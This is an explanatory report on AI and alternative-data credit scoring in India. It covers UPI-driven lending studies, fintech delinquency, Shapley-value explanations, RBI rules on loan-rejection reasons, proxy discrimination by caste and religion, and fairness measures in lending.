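| New-to-credit | 28% | 13% |

First-time borrowers gained, but people with good credit scores gained far more. Alok and colleagues think lenders used UPI records to assess first-time borrowers they couldn't assess before, while people with good scores benefited mostly because small digital loans had become cheaper and easier to arrange.

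The size of the overall effect is uncertain. The same paper also gives it as 15 per cent, and Alok and Ghosh, who both worked on the study, put it at 22 per cent in their 2026 review. All three figures are differences between areas, so none of them measures how much UPI raised lending across India.

Fintech lenders, which lend mainly through apps, did most of the new lending to people without a credit history. In the average early area, they made 1.4 extra loans a month to new-to-credit borrowers. That increase is 83 times their previous average, mostly because the average was close to zero. The speech asked banks to lend to people without a credit history, but banks expanded mainly among prime borrowers. *Breaking Barriers to Financial Access* (Alok, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), another version of the study, goes further and states that only fintechs extended credit to new-to-credit customers.

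A payment record also has to reach the lender. From 2018, banks began adopting standard connections that let customers share their records with other lenders. Credit grew most where people had early access to both UPI and these connections, while the connections had no significant effect by themselves. Cheap internet also mattered. The price of a gigabyte of data fell from 228 rupees in 2015 to 9 rupees in 2020, after the telecoms company Reliance Jio entered the market. Early exposure to UPI had no clear effect on fintech lending in places where Jio arrived late. Any lending model will have little data on traders who deal in cash or can't afford a data plan.

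Defaults rose after UPI's launch, as one would expect when lenders reach riskier people. Encouragingly, among borrowers in the same risk class, they rose no more in the early areas than elsewhere. But the data stop in January 2019, so the study can't show how these loans would have fared in the pandemic.

None of this isolates the effect of AI. Alok and colleagues had data on the loans but not on how most lenders decided to make them, and a lender could use UPI records in a simple scorecard. They did examine how one fintech made decisions on loans to roadside kiosks between 2020 and 2023. Kiosks with more UPI transactions got higher scores from its algorithm, larger loans and lower interest rates. This confirms that the lender's decisions tracked the UPI records, but not that it needed a sophisticated model to use them.

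Cramer, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in *Shadow Banks on the Rise*, which used 648 million Indian retail loans and treated weather shocks as a sign of changing demand for credit. Fintechs responded most strongly in lending without collateral, and the researchers identified technology as the fintechs' main advantage. Lighter regulation was significant for other non-bank lenders, so some of the growth in lending outside banks is unrelated to better assessment of borrowers.

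### How much payment records improve prediction

For a single lender, the best evidence that payment records predict repayment comes from Indifi, a fintech that makes unsecured loans to small businesses. Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng (2026) measured what share of each applicant's transactions was cashless and summarized the results in *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments*. They compared applicants with similar credit scores, sizes, ages and locations. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference between applicants) in the cashless share went with:

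- a chance of approval 2 percentage points higher, about a tenth above the average
- an interest rate 0.5 percentage points lower
- a loan 14 per cent larger
- a probability of default 2 percentage points lower, about 13 per cent below the average

Ghosh and colleagues favour an explanation based partly on who chooses to leave a record. An owner who plans to spend the business's money on personal things would rather use cash. Consistent with this, records of spending predicted default better than records of income, and payments to identifiable parties were more informative than anonymous ones. Applicants who already had good credit scores also gained more from paying digitally, because the records made their other signs of creditworthiness more believable. So this benefit is weaker for someone with no score.

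If bad borrowers avoid leaving records, lenders will reward people who have them, which gives bad borrowers a reason to fake them. Alok and Ghosh warn about artificial transactions. Two shopkeepers could send each other the same 5,000 rupees every day, free of charge over UPI. A lender that looks only at total sales would mistake these transfers for real business, though one that can see who paid whom might notice the pattern.

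Rishabh's study is the most useful for judging how much the data add, because he linked one company's card-terminal records to loans that the same merchants had taken from banks and other conventional lenders. He trained models on 9,578 loans and tested them on another 2,394. He measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen loan that went bad a higher risk than a randomly chosen loan that didn't. A model that guesses at random would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1.

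In the table, "hard" information means facts such as credit scores, borrowing history and industry. "Soft" information means what a lender learns through its own dealings with the borrower. Rishabh inferred this soft information from the loan's terms. "Thin-file" merchants had no credit score or no previous borrowing.

| Information in the model | All merchants | Score above 700 | Score below 700 | Thin-file |
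|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Hard and payment records | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Hard and soft | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Hard, soft and payment records | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

When a lender already knows its borrowers, payment records add the least accuracy for merchants with thin credit files, the group the governor most hopes they will help. Accuracy for these merchants rises by 2 points, from 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 5 or 6 points for merchants with credit scores. The gain is larger for an app-based lender, which has no loan officer to collect soft information. Its accuracy for thin-file merchants rises from 0.55, barely better than guessing, to 0.63. So the records look more like a cheap substitute for a loan officer than a great improvement on one. That still matters because the cost of a loan officer keeps small loans unprofitable.

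These merchants were also easier to assess than the people Malhotra described, because all of them had card terminals and even those with thin credit files had received a conventional loan.

Every model in the table used the same machine-learning method, a random forest, so the improvements come from the data. Rishabh's comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by using an older statistical model on the same records.

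Better prediction also leaves some borrowers worse off. When Rishabh added detailed payment records to hard information, the predicted risk fell for about 60 per cent of merchants and rose for the rest. It fell for 70 per cent of large merchants with good scores but only 40 per cent of small merchants with poor scores. The financial gain was largest for a selective lender. A lender that kept only the best fifth of loans would have improved its return on investment by about 5 per cent, while one that kept nearly 90 per cent would have improved it by only about 1 per cent. A bank could use the same model to reach new borrowers or to reject more applicants, and on these figures the second use would be more profitable.

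### Scoring young borrowers from their phones

Some lenders use far more than payment records. Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2020) studied a large Indian fintech that lent 10,000 to 200,000 rupees to young salaried people for up to 180 days. Their paper, *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials*, covers about 417,000 applications from 2016 to 2018, and the lender approved about 272,000 of them. Applicants let the company see which apps they had installed, how many contacts they had and whom they called.

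A credit score alone predicted default with an AUC of 0.59. Information about apps, contacts and the phone itself did about as well, at 0.60, and adding patterns from call logs raised the AUC to 0.66. For people with no credit score, the phone data without call logs reached 0.58. A lender could therefore use phone data to predict default for these people roughly as well as it could use a credit score for those who have one. That is useful, but the similar results reflect the weakness of credit scores in this group as much as the quality of the phone data.

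Some of the patterns make sense. People without a financial app were about one and a half times as likely to default as those with one, perhaps because having such an app is a sign of financial experience. Others are harder to defend to a customer, such as the finding that people with a dating app were 30 per cent more likely to default. An applicant who heard about this could quickly delete the app. Most of the extra predictive power came from the call logs, so a lender that can't lawfully or decently read them loses most of the benefit.

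If the company had approved every refused applicant whose predicted probability of default was below 10 per cent, it would have accepted about 42 per cent of the applications it turned down, or some 61,000. The default rate among approved borrowers was 12 per cent, so the researchers concluded that the company could have lent more while lowering its overall default rate.

This should be treated as a hypothesis, because nobody made those loans. The model learned from approved borrowers, and the company may have refused the others for good reasons that didn't appear in the data. In the slightly more cautious journal version, *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring*, Alok, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) said that lenders could expand credit without making defaults worse, and the abstract no longer mentioned a reduction in defaults. A convincing test would be to lend to a random sample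 of refused applicants and track how many default.

India's government has run something closer to that test, without relying on a sophisticated model. PM SVANidhi offers street vendors a first loan of 10,000 rupees without collateral, then 20,000 if they repay, then 50,000. The first loan is small enough for the lender to learn from a default without losing much. By July 2024 vendors had fully repaid 31.73 lakh of the 86.38 lakh loans, according to Alok and Ghosh, who regard the scheme as a success. Those numbers don't give a default rate, because many of the other loans may not yet have been due. The scheme also refunds 7 percentage points of interest to vendors who pay on time, which a commercial lender would have to fund itself. Still, the scheme suggests that making a small loan is sometimes a more reliable way to find out who will repay than trying to predict it.

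### More credit and too much debt

Fintechs have expanded fastest in small unsecured loans, and these loans are showing strain. The RBI covered them in its Financial Stability Report of June 2026. Kotak Neo's *RBI Financial Stability Report 2026* gives the figures below, which are for personal loans under 50,000 rupees at the end of March 2026. A loan is delinquent when the borrower has fallen behind on payments.

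| Lender | Share of the market | Delinquent |
|---|---|---|
| Fintechs | 56.8% | 6.4% |
| Other non-bank lenders, including housing finance companies | 30.7% | 5.7% |
| Banks | 10.1% | 4.1% |

Two years earlier, the delinquency rate at fintechs had been a little over 4 per cent, according to Ease My Prep's *Personal loan defaults up in fintech firms* (2026). Fintechs choose to serve riskier people, and about half of their unsecured loans went to borrowers under 35, so their higher delinquency rate doesn't prove that their models are worse than banks'. The rise in that rate over time is harder to explain by their choice of borrowers.

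Fast growth may also be holding down the delinquency rate, because new loans have had little time to go bad. Fintech lending in this segment grew by 41.6 per cent in a year, about twice as fast as the segment as a whole, according to Vision IAS's *Fintechs capture 57% share of small personal loans as stress mounts* (2026). Dividing the same delinquent loans by the previous year's smaller total would give a rate of about 9 per cent instead of 6.4. That is too pessimistic, because many small loans last only a few months and borrowers will have repaid most of the previous year's already. The rate for loans old enough to judge probably lies between the two.

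Lenders can keep making money while this happens. In the invented example, a lender with cheap assessment breaks even at a default rate of 13.6 per cent, so it would still profit at 6.4 per cent and have no reason to stop. Malhotra's case should be judged by whether borrowers end up better off, which is a stricter test than profit.

Alok and Ghosh call the lack of data on how people use these loans a major blind spot. A borrower who buys a sewing machine can repay the loan from what they earn with it, while a loan for a wedding or a phone has to be repaid from other income. In some districts the average number of active loans per borrower rose from 1.2 in 2019 to 2.8 in 2023, which could mean that people had better access to credit or that they were borrowing from one lender to repay another. The RBI found in December 2025 that borrowers with unsecured loans from five or more lenders had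 elevated rates of bad debt, according to The Week's *Majority of retail slippages from unsecured loans pvt banks lead* (2025).

Scoring models can make this worse even if they are all accurate. Suppose five lenders assess the tailor on the same Monday. Each correctly predicts that she could repay 20,000 rupees and lends it to her, so by Tuesday she owes 100,000. The remedy is faster reporting to credit bureaus and a check on total repayments as a share of income, neither of which requires AI. Account Aggregators could also help, since a full set of bank statements shows instalments going to other lenders.

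The main reply to the worry about over-borrowing is that Indian household credit looks healthy overall. Household debt was 45.5 per cent of GDP, and borrower quality was improving even as debt rose, according to Outlook Money's *Household Debt Hits 45.5 Per Cent of GDP*. Bad loans made up only 1.7 per cent of banks' unsecured retail lending in March 2026, Jain reported in *The Pattern #210*, a newsletter from the lending-software company FinBox. So the strain is concentrated in very small loans and among people with several lenders, and those are the loans a newly "bankable" person is most likely to be offered.

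Microfinance shows how a lending boom can leave the poor with less access to credit than before. *What India's Financial Stability Report reveals about its credit landscape* (2026), a sponsored feature in Business Today, reported that the number of borrowers fell from 8.4 crore to 7.1 crore after rapid growth and a surge in missed payments, and warned that the 1.3 crore no longer borrowing might go back to informal moneylenders. Microfinance credit had shrunk for six quarters in a row by September 2025, according to Business Standard's *Microfin borrower indebtedness rises marginally in Sept after two-year dip*. AI didn't cause this decline, since microfinance relied more on group lending and field staff than on algorithms, but faster approval would make it easier for lenders to lend too much too fast again.

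### What happens in a downturn

A lending model trained on data from good years has few examples of what happens when many customers lose income at once. During the pandemic, many digital lenders had more defaults than they expected, according to Alok and Ghosh, who think some errors in lending algorithms may become visible only under economic stress.

The break-even example shows why this matters so much for newly approved borrowers. With cheap assessment, the lender expects to earn 500 rupees on a loan to someone with a 10 per cent probability of default. If a recession doubles that probability, it expects to lose 900 rupees. If the lender requires every loan to break even at double the expected default rate, its cut-off falls from 13.6 to 6.8 per cent. That is slightly below the 7.1 per cent cut-off it used when an employee did the assessment, so cheaper assessment no longer lets it approve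 more borrowers.

Lenders don't have to be that strict, because they can accept losses in bad years if they set aside enough profit in good ones. But if they expand credit because assessment is cheap, they need larger reserves, which make that credit more expensive. Unsecured loans are especially exposed because the lender has nothing to repossess and, as Jain points out, repayment depends entirely on the borrower's income holding up.

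One advantage of payment records in a downturn is that they arrive daily. A fall in shopkeepers' sales shows up in their UPI receipts long before it appears in annual accounts or missed repayments, so a lender could tighten its cut-off within weeks. That would protect the lender, but it would also deny small businesses credit when they need it most, and if many lenders did it together, they could deepen the slump.

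### Who gets the extra loans

In September 2026 Malhotra said that modern underwriting had made it commercially viable to reach people at the margins "in ways unimaginable a generation ago". In the same speech he complained that the industry still concentrates on customers it already knows, which needs explaining if he is right about viability.

The simplest explanation is that a small loan can be viable and still be less attractive to a bank than a larger one. Suppose a bank can lend 200,000 rupees to a known customer and earn 20,000, or lend 20,000 to the tailor and earn 2,000. Cutting assessment costs by 900 rupees per loan greatly improves the profit on the tailor's loan and barely affects the profit on the larger one. But the larger loan still brings in ten times as much income, and the bank has limited staff, capital and management attention.

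The record so far fits this explanation. UPI raised lending to prime borrowers most, and the share of new loans going to first-time borrowers fell in 2024 on Hariharan's figures. IANS's *Personal loans above Rs 1 lakh gain momentum* (2026) reports that even fintech lenders shifted towards larger loans as their loan books grew by 21.2 per cent in the year to June 2026. It also reports that they were expanding beyond the biggest cities, so some of the growth may still be reaching new people.

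India's newer lending infrastructure could change this, but the available totals don't show whether it has. Official figures count the accounts linked to Account Aggregators and the lenders on the ULI, not loans. Malhotra promoted both systems in September without giving the number of loans made through either. Even that number wouldn't be enough to test his claim, which would require knowing how many new-to-credit borrowers received a loan because of these systems and how many of them repaid.

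### Spotting borrowers before they default

Malhotra also wants banks to use predictive models after making a loan, so they can counsel borrowers heading for default.

Rishabh tested the prediction half of this idea. He updated his best loan-approval model's predictions every 30 days with the merchant's latest card-terminal records. After 180 days, the AUC of the version using broad payment measures had risen by 7 points. Falling sales growth was among the most useful signs of trouble, and recent records mattered more than those from before the loan.

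The warnings were informative but weak. For loans that eventually went bad, the average predicted probability of falling behind rose from about 11 per cent at the start to 16 per cent after 180 days. If those probabilities are accurate, about 84 of every 100 merchants given a 16 per cent probability would not fall behind. A version with more detailed transaction data reached 14 per cent within two months, a month sooner than the simpler one, but its advantage shrank as more records came in.

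An unreliable warning can still be useful if the response is cheap. Suppose 80 of 1,000 borrowers will default. A model flags 48 of them, along with 138 who would have repaid, so about three in four of its warnings are false. Calling all 186 at 50 rupees each costs 9,300 rupees. On the loan in the earlier example, preventing one default is worth 14,000 rupees to the lender, because it avoids a loss of 12,000 and earns 2,000. The calls are therefore worth making if they prevent just one of the 48 defaults.

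The same warnings would do harm if the bank responded by cutting credit lines or demanding early repayment. Most of the people affected would have been fine, and losing credit might push some of them into default. The bank has a selfish reason to do it anyway, because when a borrower owes several lenders and can't repay them all, the lender that acts first is likely to recover the most.

Nobody in Rishabh's study received counselling, so it doesn't show whether early help prevents defaults. A bank could find out fairly easily by flagging borrowers as usual, offering a random half of them a call and a revised repayment schedule, and comparing defaults a year later. It should also count how many of the borrowers still had access to credit.

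## Opaque and biased lending decisions

Indian banks already have to give rejected applicants the main reasons in writing, and the RBI forbids them to discriminate by sex, caste or religion. Complex models make both duties harder to meet, because the reasons for a decision can't be read directly from the model, and it can disadvantage a community even without data on who belongs to it. But loan officers' reasons are hard to discern too. In two Indian studies that compared people's lending choices with an algorithm's, the algorithm selected safer borrowers, and in one of them the lenders' favouritism disappeared once they saw its suggestions.

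### Reading a scorecard

Suppose a carpenter with two small loans applies for another 20,000 rupees. A lender using a traditional scorecard assigns points for a few facts about him and compares the total with a pass mark of, say, 85.

| Fact | Points on offer | The carpenter | His points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 for under a year, 25 for one to three years, 40 for longer | Two years | 25 |
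| Other active loans | 50 for none, 30 for one, 5 for two or more | Two | 5 |
| Sales in the past six months | 40 if rising, 30 if steady, 10 if falling | Falling | 10 |

The applicant scores 40, so the lender refuses the loan. An employee can work out the reasons by hand. Compared with the best possible answers, he lost 45 points for his other loans, 30 for falling sales and 15 for his short payment history. With no other loans, he would have scored 85 and passed.

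The card is easy to read because it treats each fact separately, which is also its weakness. The carpenter lost 20 points for having falling rather than steady sales, and someone with no debts would lose the same 20, although a drop in sales is far more worrying when there are instalments to pay. A designer can add a line for that combination but has to think of it first. A random forest, the method Rishabh used on merchants' payment records, finds such combinations automatically. It averages the results of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. No employee could work out from hundreds of these trees why the carpenter's predicted probability of default was 21 per cent.

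### Dividing a score with Shapley values

Lenders can run a second program to explain the first one's predictions. One common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners. In the carpenter's case, the method divides the gap between his predicted risk and the average applicant's among the facts about him.

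The program starts by finding what the model would predict from each possible combination of facts:

| Facts about the carpenter | Predicted probability of default |
|---|---|
| None (the average applicant) | 10% |
| Falling sales | 12% |
| Other loans | 14% |
| Short payment history | 11% |
| Falling sales and other loans | 20% |
| Falling sales and short history | 13% |
| Other loans and short history | 15% |
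| All three | 21% |

The program has to account for 11 percentage points. Falling sales add 2 points if the program introduces them before the other loans (from 10 to 12) but 6 if it introduces them afterwards (from 14 to 20). Each happens in half of the six possible orders, so the Shapley value of falling sales is the average, 4 points. The same calculation gives the other loans 6 points. The short payment history adds 1 point in any order, which brings the total to 11.

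In general, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the prediction from that group alone. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Three features make 8 combinations, but 30 make more than a billion, so practical software takes samples or uses shortcuts based on the model's structure.

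### How the explanation can mislead

The carpenter mainly wants to know what he would have to change. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose probability of default exceeds 13.6 per cent, the break-even rate with cheap assessment in the earlier example. The table shows that the model's estimate for him is 13 per cent when it takes everything except his debts into account, so with an ordinary level of debt he would probably have got the loan. The Shapley value of his other loans is only 6, which could suggest that paying them off would lower his probability of default from 21 to 15 per cent, still too high for approval. The Shapley value understates the effect because it attributes to falling sales half of the extra risk that the debts and falling sales create together.

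A counterfactual explanation answers his question better. The program searches for a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as having one fewer loan. There may be several such changes, but some will be useless to him, such as having started to accept digital payments five years ago.

Overlapping features can also change the order of the reasons. Suppose the lender gives the model both the number of his other loans and his total monthly instalments, which carry nearly the same information. If the model relies on them equally, each gets 3 of the 6 points, and falling sales move to the top of the list with 4. The lender would then tell him that falling sales were the main reason, although his debts raised his score more.

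The predictions in the table have a further problem. The model needs all three facts to make a prediction, so to isolate the effect of falling sales, the program usually fills in the other two from other applicants' records and averages the results. Some of the resulting applicants are absurd, such as a shop with three customers a month and a turnover of 5 lakh rupees. The training data contained no applicants like that, so the model's predictions for them are close to arbitrary, yet they feed into the explanation. A dishonest lender could even build a model that detects these artificial applicants and applies an innocent rule to them but a different rule to real ones.

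Asking a language model to explain its own decision is even less reliable. It can write a fluent, polite reason for a loan refusal, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the refusal.

Shapley values are more useful to the people who run the model than to the carpenter. A developer who looks at ten thousand of them may discover that an applicant's postal code drives a large share of refusals, which no single letter would reveal. Swaminathan (2026), in *AI in finance*, said that a customer deserves a clear reason for an important decision, while managers need to understand how the model behaves and where it fails. The June draft of the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) defines explainability in terms of the important factors behind a result. A bare list of Shapley values might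 well meet that definition, but it would still leave the carpenter with the wrong idea about his loans.

### What a refused borrower can demand

When Malhotra said that a business refused a loan is entitled to know why, he was largely restating an existing rule for banks. The Reserve Bank of India's conduct rules for small finance banks, which mainly serve small borrowers, require them to give rejected applicants the main reasons in writing. This requirement covers credit cards and loans of every size.

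The Reserve Bank of India's (2025) draft rules for ordinary commercial banks, published that October, contain the same duty in nearly the same words. *RBI invites public comments* (Reserve Bank of India, 2025) describes the draft as a consolidation of existing instructions on an "as-is" basis. The final version took effect on 28 November 2025, according to TaxGuru's *RBI (Commercial Banks – Responsible Business Conduct) Directions, 2025*.

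Banks' own promises vary. Axis Bank says it will send written reasons within one month. State-owned UCO Bank's *Fair Practice Code* offers them only "wherever possible", which is weaker than the RBI's wording.

The RBI's wording gives banks wide discretion over what they explain. A bank must give the reasons that, "in the opinion of" the bank, led to the refusal, but the clause sets no test of whether those reasons match what the model did. A bank could write that the applicant's internal score was too low without explaining why. The duty also applies only to rejections. If the bank offers the carpenter half the amount at a higher rate, it has to tell him the terms but not why he got them. And people whom a marketing model never selects for a pre-approved offer have no decision to question.

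An applicant who is refused a loan can dispute the decision, and someone at least one level above the original decision-maker must hear the complaint. This is a sensible protection against a prejudiced branch manager, but it does little against a flawed model if the senior officer looks up the same score and agrees with it.

The RBI has long required this kind of human review for some high-risk refusals. According to an RBI circular reproduced by TaxGuru, banks that propose to reject an applicant from the Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes under a government programme must refer the decision to the next level up and state the reasons clearly. Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes are official categories for communities that have faced caste exclusion and for tribal peoples. An older RBI version of the circular lists another on rejecting such applications, dated January 1984, about four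 decades before calls for similar oversight of AI.

Borrowers have weaker protection at non-bank lenders. The Reserve Bank of India's (2025) draft rules for these companies include a fair-practices code that doesn't require them to give reasons for rejecting a loan application. A lender would have to disclose how it grades risk and why it charges customers different rates, but this general policy wouldn't explain the decision in an individual case. The draft code bars discrimination on grounds of disability but, unlike the bank rules, doesn't mention sex, caste or religion. Most fintechs that lend to first-time borrowers aren't banks, so under the draft, the people most likely to be assessed by an algorithm would have the weakest claim to an explanation.

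Business Standard (2025) reported that credit bureaus must alert customers when a lender looks at their report, and that a lender must explain any refusal to correct a customer's data. These rules help a borrower whose bureau record still shows a loan he has repaid, but not one whose bank statement was misread by the lender's software, for example by counting a transfer from his brother as a loan.

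Rabi Sankar (2025) pointed out in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that an institution typically has to give its reasons when it denies a service, so a lack of explainability may also restrict the use of AI tools. If a less explainable model is only slightly more accurate than a scorecard, a bank may do better with the scorecard, whose reasons it can defend.

### Past decisions as training data

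To tell whether a lender treats a whole community badly, someone has to compare many of its decisions and ask what causes any differences, because an explanation of one refusal can't show this.

One source of bias is the lender's own past decisions. Suppose a branch manager approved people from one community only when he was almost certain they would repay. If developers train a model to predict which applications he approved, it will apply his stricter standard to that community at every branch. Developers can avoid this by training the model to predict repayment instead. Because only the safest applicants from that community got loans, its borrowers would look unusually reliable, and the model might even favour applicants from that community.

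But repayment records can carry prejudice as well. If the manager quietly gave favoured customers an extra month whenever they were late, but reported equally late customers at once, the favoured customers' records would look cleaner. A model trained on those records would learn that the favoured group is safer. The records partly reflect how the bank treated borrowers, although they seem to show only how borrowers behaved. This is why Swaminathan warned that unfair outcomes in credit can be hard to detect beneath an objective surface.

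### Features that stand in for caste or religion

Deleting caste and religion from the data doesn't stop a model from responding to them. A surname often indicates both. Postal codes can too, because many Indian neighbourhoods and villages are divided by community. Payments to a particular temple or mosque and a phone's language setting can also indicate them.

Several weak clues together can identify members of a group quite well. Suppose 20 per cent of applicants belong to a particular community, and each clue is twice as common inside it as outside. For simplicity, suppose the clues are independent within each group. The odds that a random applicant is a member start at 1 to 4 and double with each clue the applicant has. After three clues they are 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. After five they are 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. A lending model may have hundreds of features, and it can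 sort people by caste even if caste is not one of them.

Phone data are especially likely to reveal a borrower's caste or religion. Alok and colleagues found that young borrowers' social connections and the "deep social footprints" in their call logs were useful for scoring them. People mostly call relatives, friends and colleagues, and Indian families mostly marry within their caste and religion, so call logs, the most useful of the phone data, partly reflect a borrower's community.

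Almost everything about a person's finances is correlated with the groups they belong to, so a lender shouldn't drop every feature that is. It should check whether a feature still predicts default among people of the same community. Falling sales, for example, carry information about risk if they predict default among both Hindus and Muslims. A postal code is probably a proxy for religion if it predicts default across all applicants but not within either community. The check requires the lender to know each applicant's community, which it often doesn't.

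The RBI's rules don't make clear how much of this indirect discrimination is allowed. They bar banks from discriminating "on grounds of" sex, caste and religion, but don't list geography or occupation, which Malhotra also warned about. A model that rejects everyone in a poor district might therefore not break the rule, unless the district is a proxy for caste or religion and the RBI treats that as discrimination on those grounds. Some banks promise more than the rule requires. Bandhan Bank's *Fair Practices Code of Lenders* (2025) adds descent and financial status to the forbidden grounds, though no lender could ignore an applicant's financial status altogether.

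### When the data are thin

A lender can exclude a whole group simply because it has less information about that group than about others, even if its scores are accurate, its data reflect no past prejudice and none of its variables acts as a proxy for caste.

Suppose that in each of two groups, 90 per cent of people would repay a loan. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is 92 per cent or more. The lender's data distinguish well between people in group A, so 80 per cent of them get a prediction of 95 per cent and the rest get 70 per cent. The data don't distinguish between people in group B, so everyone in it gets the group's average of 90 per cent.

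| For every 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 90 | 90 |
| Scores | 80 people at 95%, 20 at 70% | 100 people at 90% |
| Approved | 80 | 0 |
| Would repay and approved | 76 | 0 |
| Would repay but refused | 14 | 90 |

Every score in the table is correct in the sense that, for example, 90 per cent of people with a score of 90 repay. The two groups are equally creditworthy, but a reliable member of group A has an 84 per cent chance of a loan (76 out of 90), while group B gets no loans.

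The result depends heavily on the cut-off. A lender that lowers it from 92 to 90 approves all of group B but still only 80 per cent of group A. Thin data help a group when the cut-off is below the group's average and hurt it when the cut-off is above, so people with little data lose most when lenders are cautious.

Lowering the cost of assessment can remove this kind of exclusion even if predictions do not improve. In the earlier example, a lender that spends 880 rupees assessing each applicant breaks even at a default rate of 8 per cent, which gives the 92 per cent cut-off used here. If software cuts the cost to 100 rupees, the cut-off falls to 86.4 per cent and everyone in group B qualifies, including the 10 in every 100 who will default.

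Better data would be a more precise remedy. If cash-flow records let the lender sort group B as well as it sorts group A, 80 per cent of group B would get loans at the original cut-off. This is the strongest fairness argument for alternative data, and it conflicts with the advice to remove features. A bank that deletes a useful feature because it is correlated with caste may end up sorting applicants from a poorer community as badly as the lender sorts group B.

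In India, many women are probably in a position similar to group B's, since women in poorer countries are more likely than men to lack a phone or an identity document. People in places where cheap mobile internet arrived late are another example. The merchants with thin credit files in Rishabh's study are a documented case.

### Loan officers and algorithms compared

A lending model should be compared with the person it would assist or replace. Like a random forest, a loan officer can't show exactly how he reached a decision, and the explanation he writes on a form may not be the true one.

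Tantri (2021), in *Fintech for the Poor*, studied individual loan applications from an Indian bank where officers relied heavily on soft information. Refused applicants have no repayment records, so Tantri made use of the officers' incentives, which made the same officer more lenient at some times of the month than at others. In a lenient week, an officer approves people he would have refused in a strict one, and their repayment records show whether such borderline applicants repay.

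The algorithm could lend 60 per cent more than the loan officers at the same delinquency rate, or cut delinquency by 33 per cent at the same approval rate. It remained more efficient than the officers when Tantri prevented it from discriminating against disadvantaged social groups, which undercuts the claim that a bank has to choose between fairness and profit.

The officers' changing leniency is itself unfair, since two identical applicants could get different decisions depending on the date. However, the evidence comes from a single bank, and the algorithm's decisions were hypothetical. Nobody tested whether officers would have followed its recommendations.

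D'Acunto et al. (2021) studied real choices on an Indian platform where individuals lend their own money to strangers. The platform screens borrowers and scores their risk before lenders see them. Lenders first chose borrowers on their own, and later an automated adviser suggested matches.

When lenders chose borrowers themselves, they were systematically more likely to fund people from social groups they preferred. The imbalance disappeared once they saw the automated matches, which the vast majority didn't override. Without the matches, default rates on their loans were 8 per cent higher and their returns were up to 7.3 percentage points lower. Almost all of this loss came from lending to high-risk borrowers within the favoured groups.

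This is good evidence that bias can persist even when it costs lenders money. A bank's loan officers have less to lose than these lenders did, because the bank bears the loss from a bad loan, so there is little reason to expect them to be fairer. The study is weaker evidence that algorithms are fair, because the researchers showed only that this one tool's matches were uncorrelated with social groups. All the borrowers had also already passed the platform's screening, so the study could not have revealed whether that screening was harder on some communities.

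Neither study involved a model with access to call logs, apps and hundreds of other clues to an applicant's community. But both show that a bank shouldn't reject an algorithm for being biased without measuring its officers by the same standard. The algorithm is also easier to test, because a bank can run the same application through it a thousand times with small changes, while an officer would soon notice the repetition.

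### Testing a language model for bias

Some banks may use a general language model to read loan files and recommend decisions. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, including what people have written about caste and religion, so a bank can't check the training data for prejudice as it could check its own loan records.

It can run a paired test instead. The tester gives the model each application twice, changing only the surname, and counts how often the recommendation changes. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 pairs, each with one surname common among upper castes and one common among Dalits, the communities once called untouchable. Both versions get the same recommendation in 900 pairs. The model recommends approving only the upper-caste version in 70 pairs and only the Dalit version in 30.

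The difference in approval rates is only 4 percentage points, but chance is a very poor explanation for it. If surnames made no difference, the 100 mixed results should split about evenly, give or take 5 or so. A split of 70 to 30 is off by 20, four times that typical deviation. The tester should also run identical copies of some applications, because language models can give different answers to the same question.

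A bank can fix bias based on surnames by hiding them. The paired test changes the surname but keeps the address, school, occupation and bank statement the same, so it doesn't detect bias that works through those details. American tests for racial bias in mortgage lending can't replace Indian tests, because they don't cover the names and neighbourhoods that signal caste.

### Two measures of fairness

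To find out whether real decisions are fair, a bank has to say what it means by fair. One measure is equal approval rates, which researchers call demographic parity. The lender approves the same share of each group:

$$P(\text{approve} \mid A) = P(\text{approve} \mid B)$$

Another is equal opportunity, which counts only the people who would repay. Reliable applicants have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

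$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{would repay}, A) = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{would repay}, B)$$

The lender with thin data fails both measures, with approval rates of 80 and 0 per cent overall and 84 and 0 per cent for reliable applicants. The two measures conflict when groups differ in how many people would repay. Suppose 90 in every 100 applicants would repay in one town but only 60 in another, perhaps because a factory closed there. A model that approved exactly the people who would repay would satisfy equal opportunity, since every reliable applicant would get a loan. But it would fail equal approval, because its approval rates would be 90 and 60 per cent.

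The lender could equalise the rates by approving 75 people in each town. In the first town it would have to refuse 15 people who would have repaid, so a reliable applicant's chance of approval would fall to 83 per cent. In the second it would lend to 15 people who would default. Approval rates would then be equal, but reliable applicants would no longer have the same chance of a loan in both towns. A more accurate model would not solve this, because the first one already predicted repayment perfectly.

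Equal opportunity seems the better standard for lending, because a loan doesn't help someone who can't repay it. The argument for equal approval rates is that differences in repayment may result from past exclusion. A community that banks ignored for generations will have smaller savings to fall back on, and a lender that refuses it for that reason helps keep those savings small. India already addresses part of this history openly, through lending targets and subsidised loans for disadvantaged groups, instead of adjusting a score.

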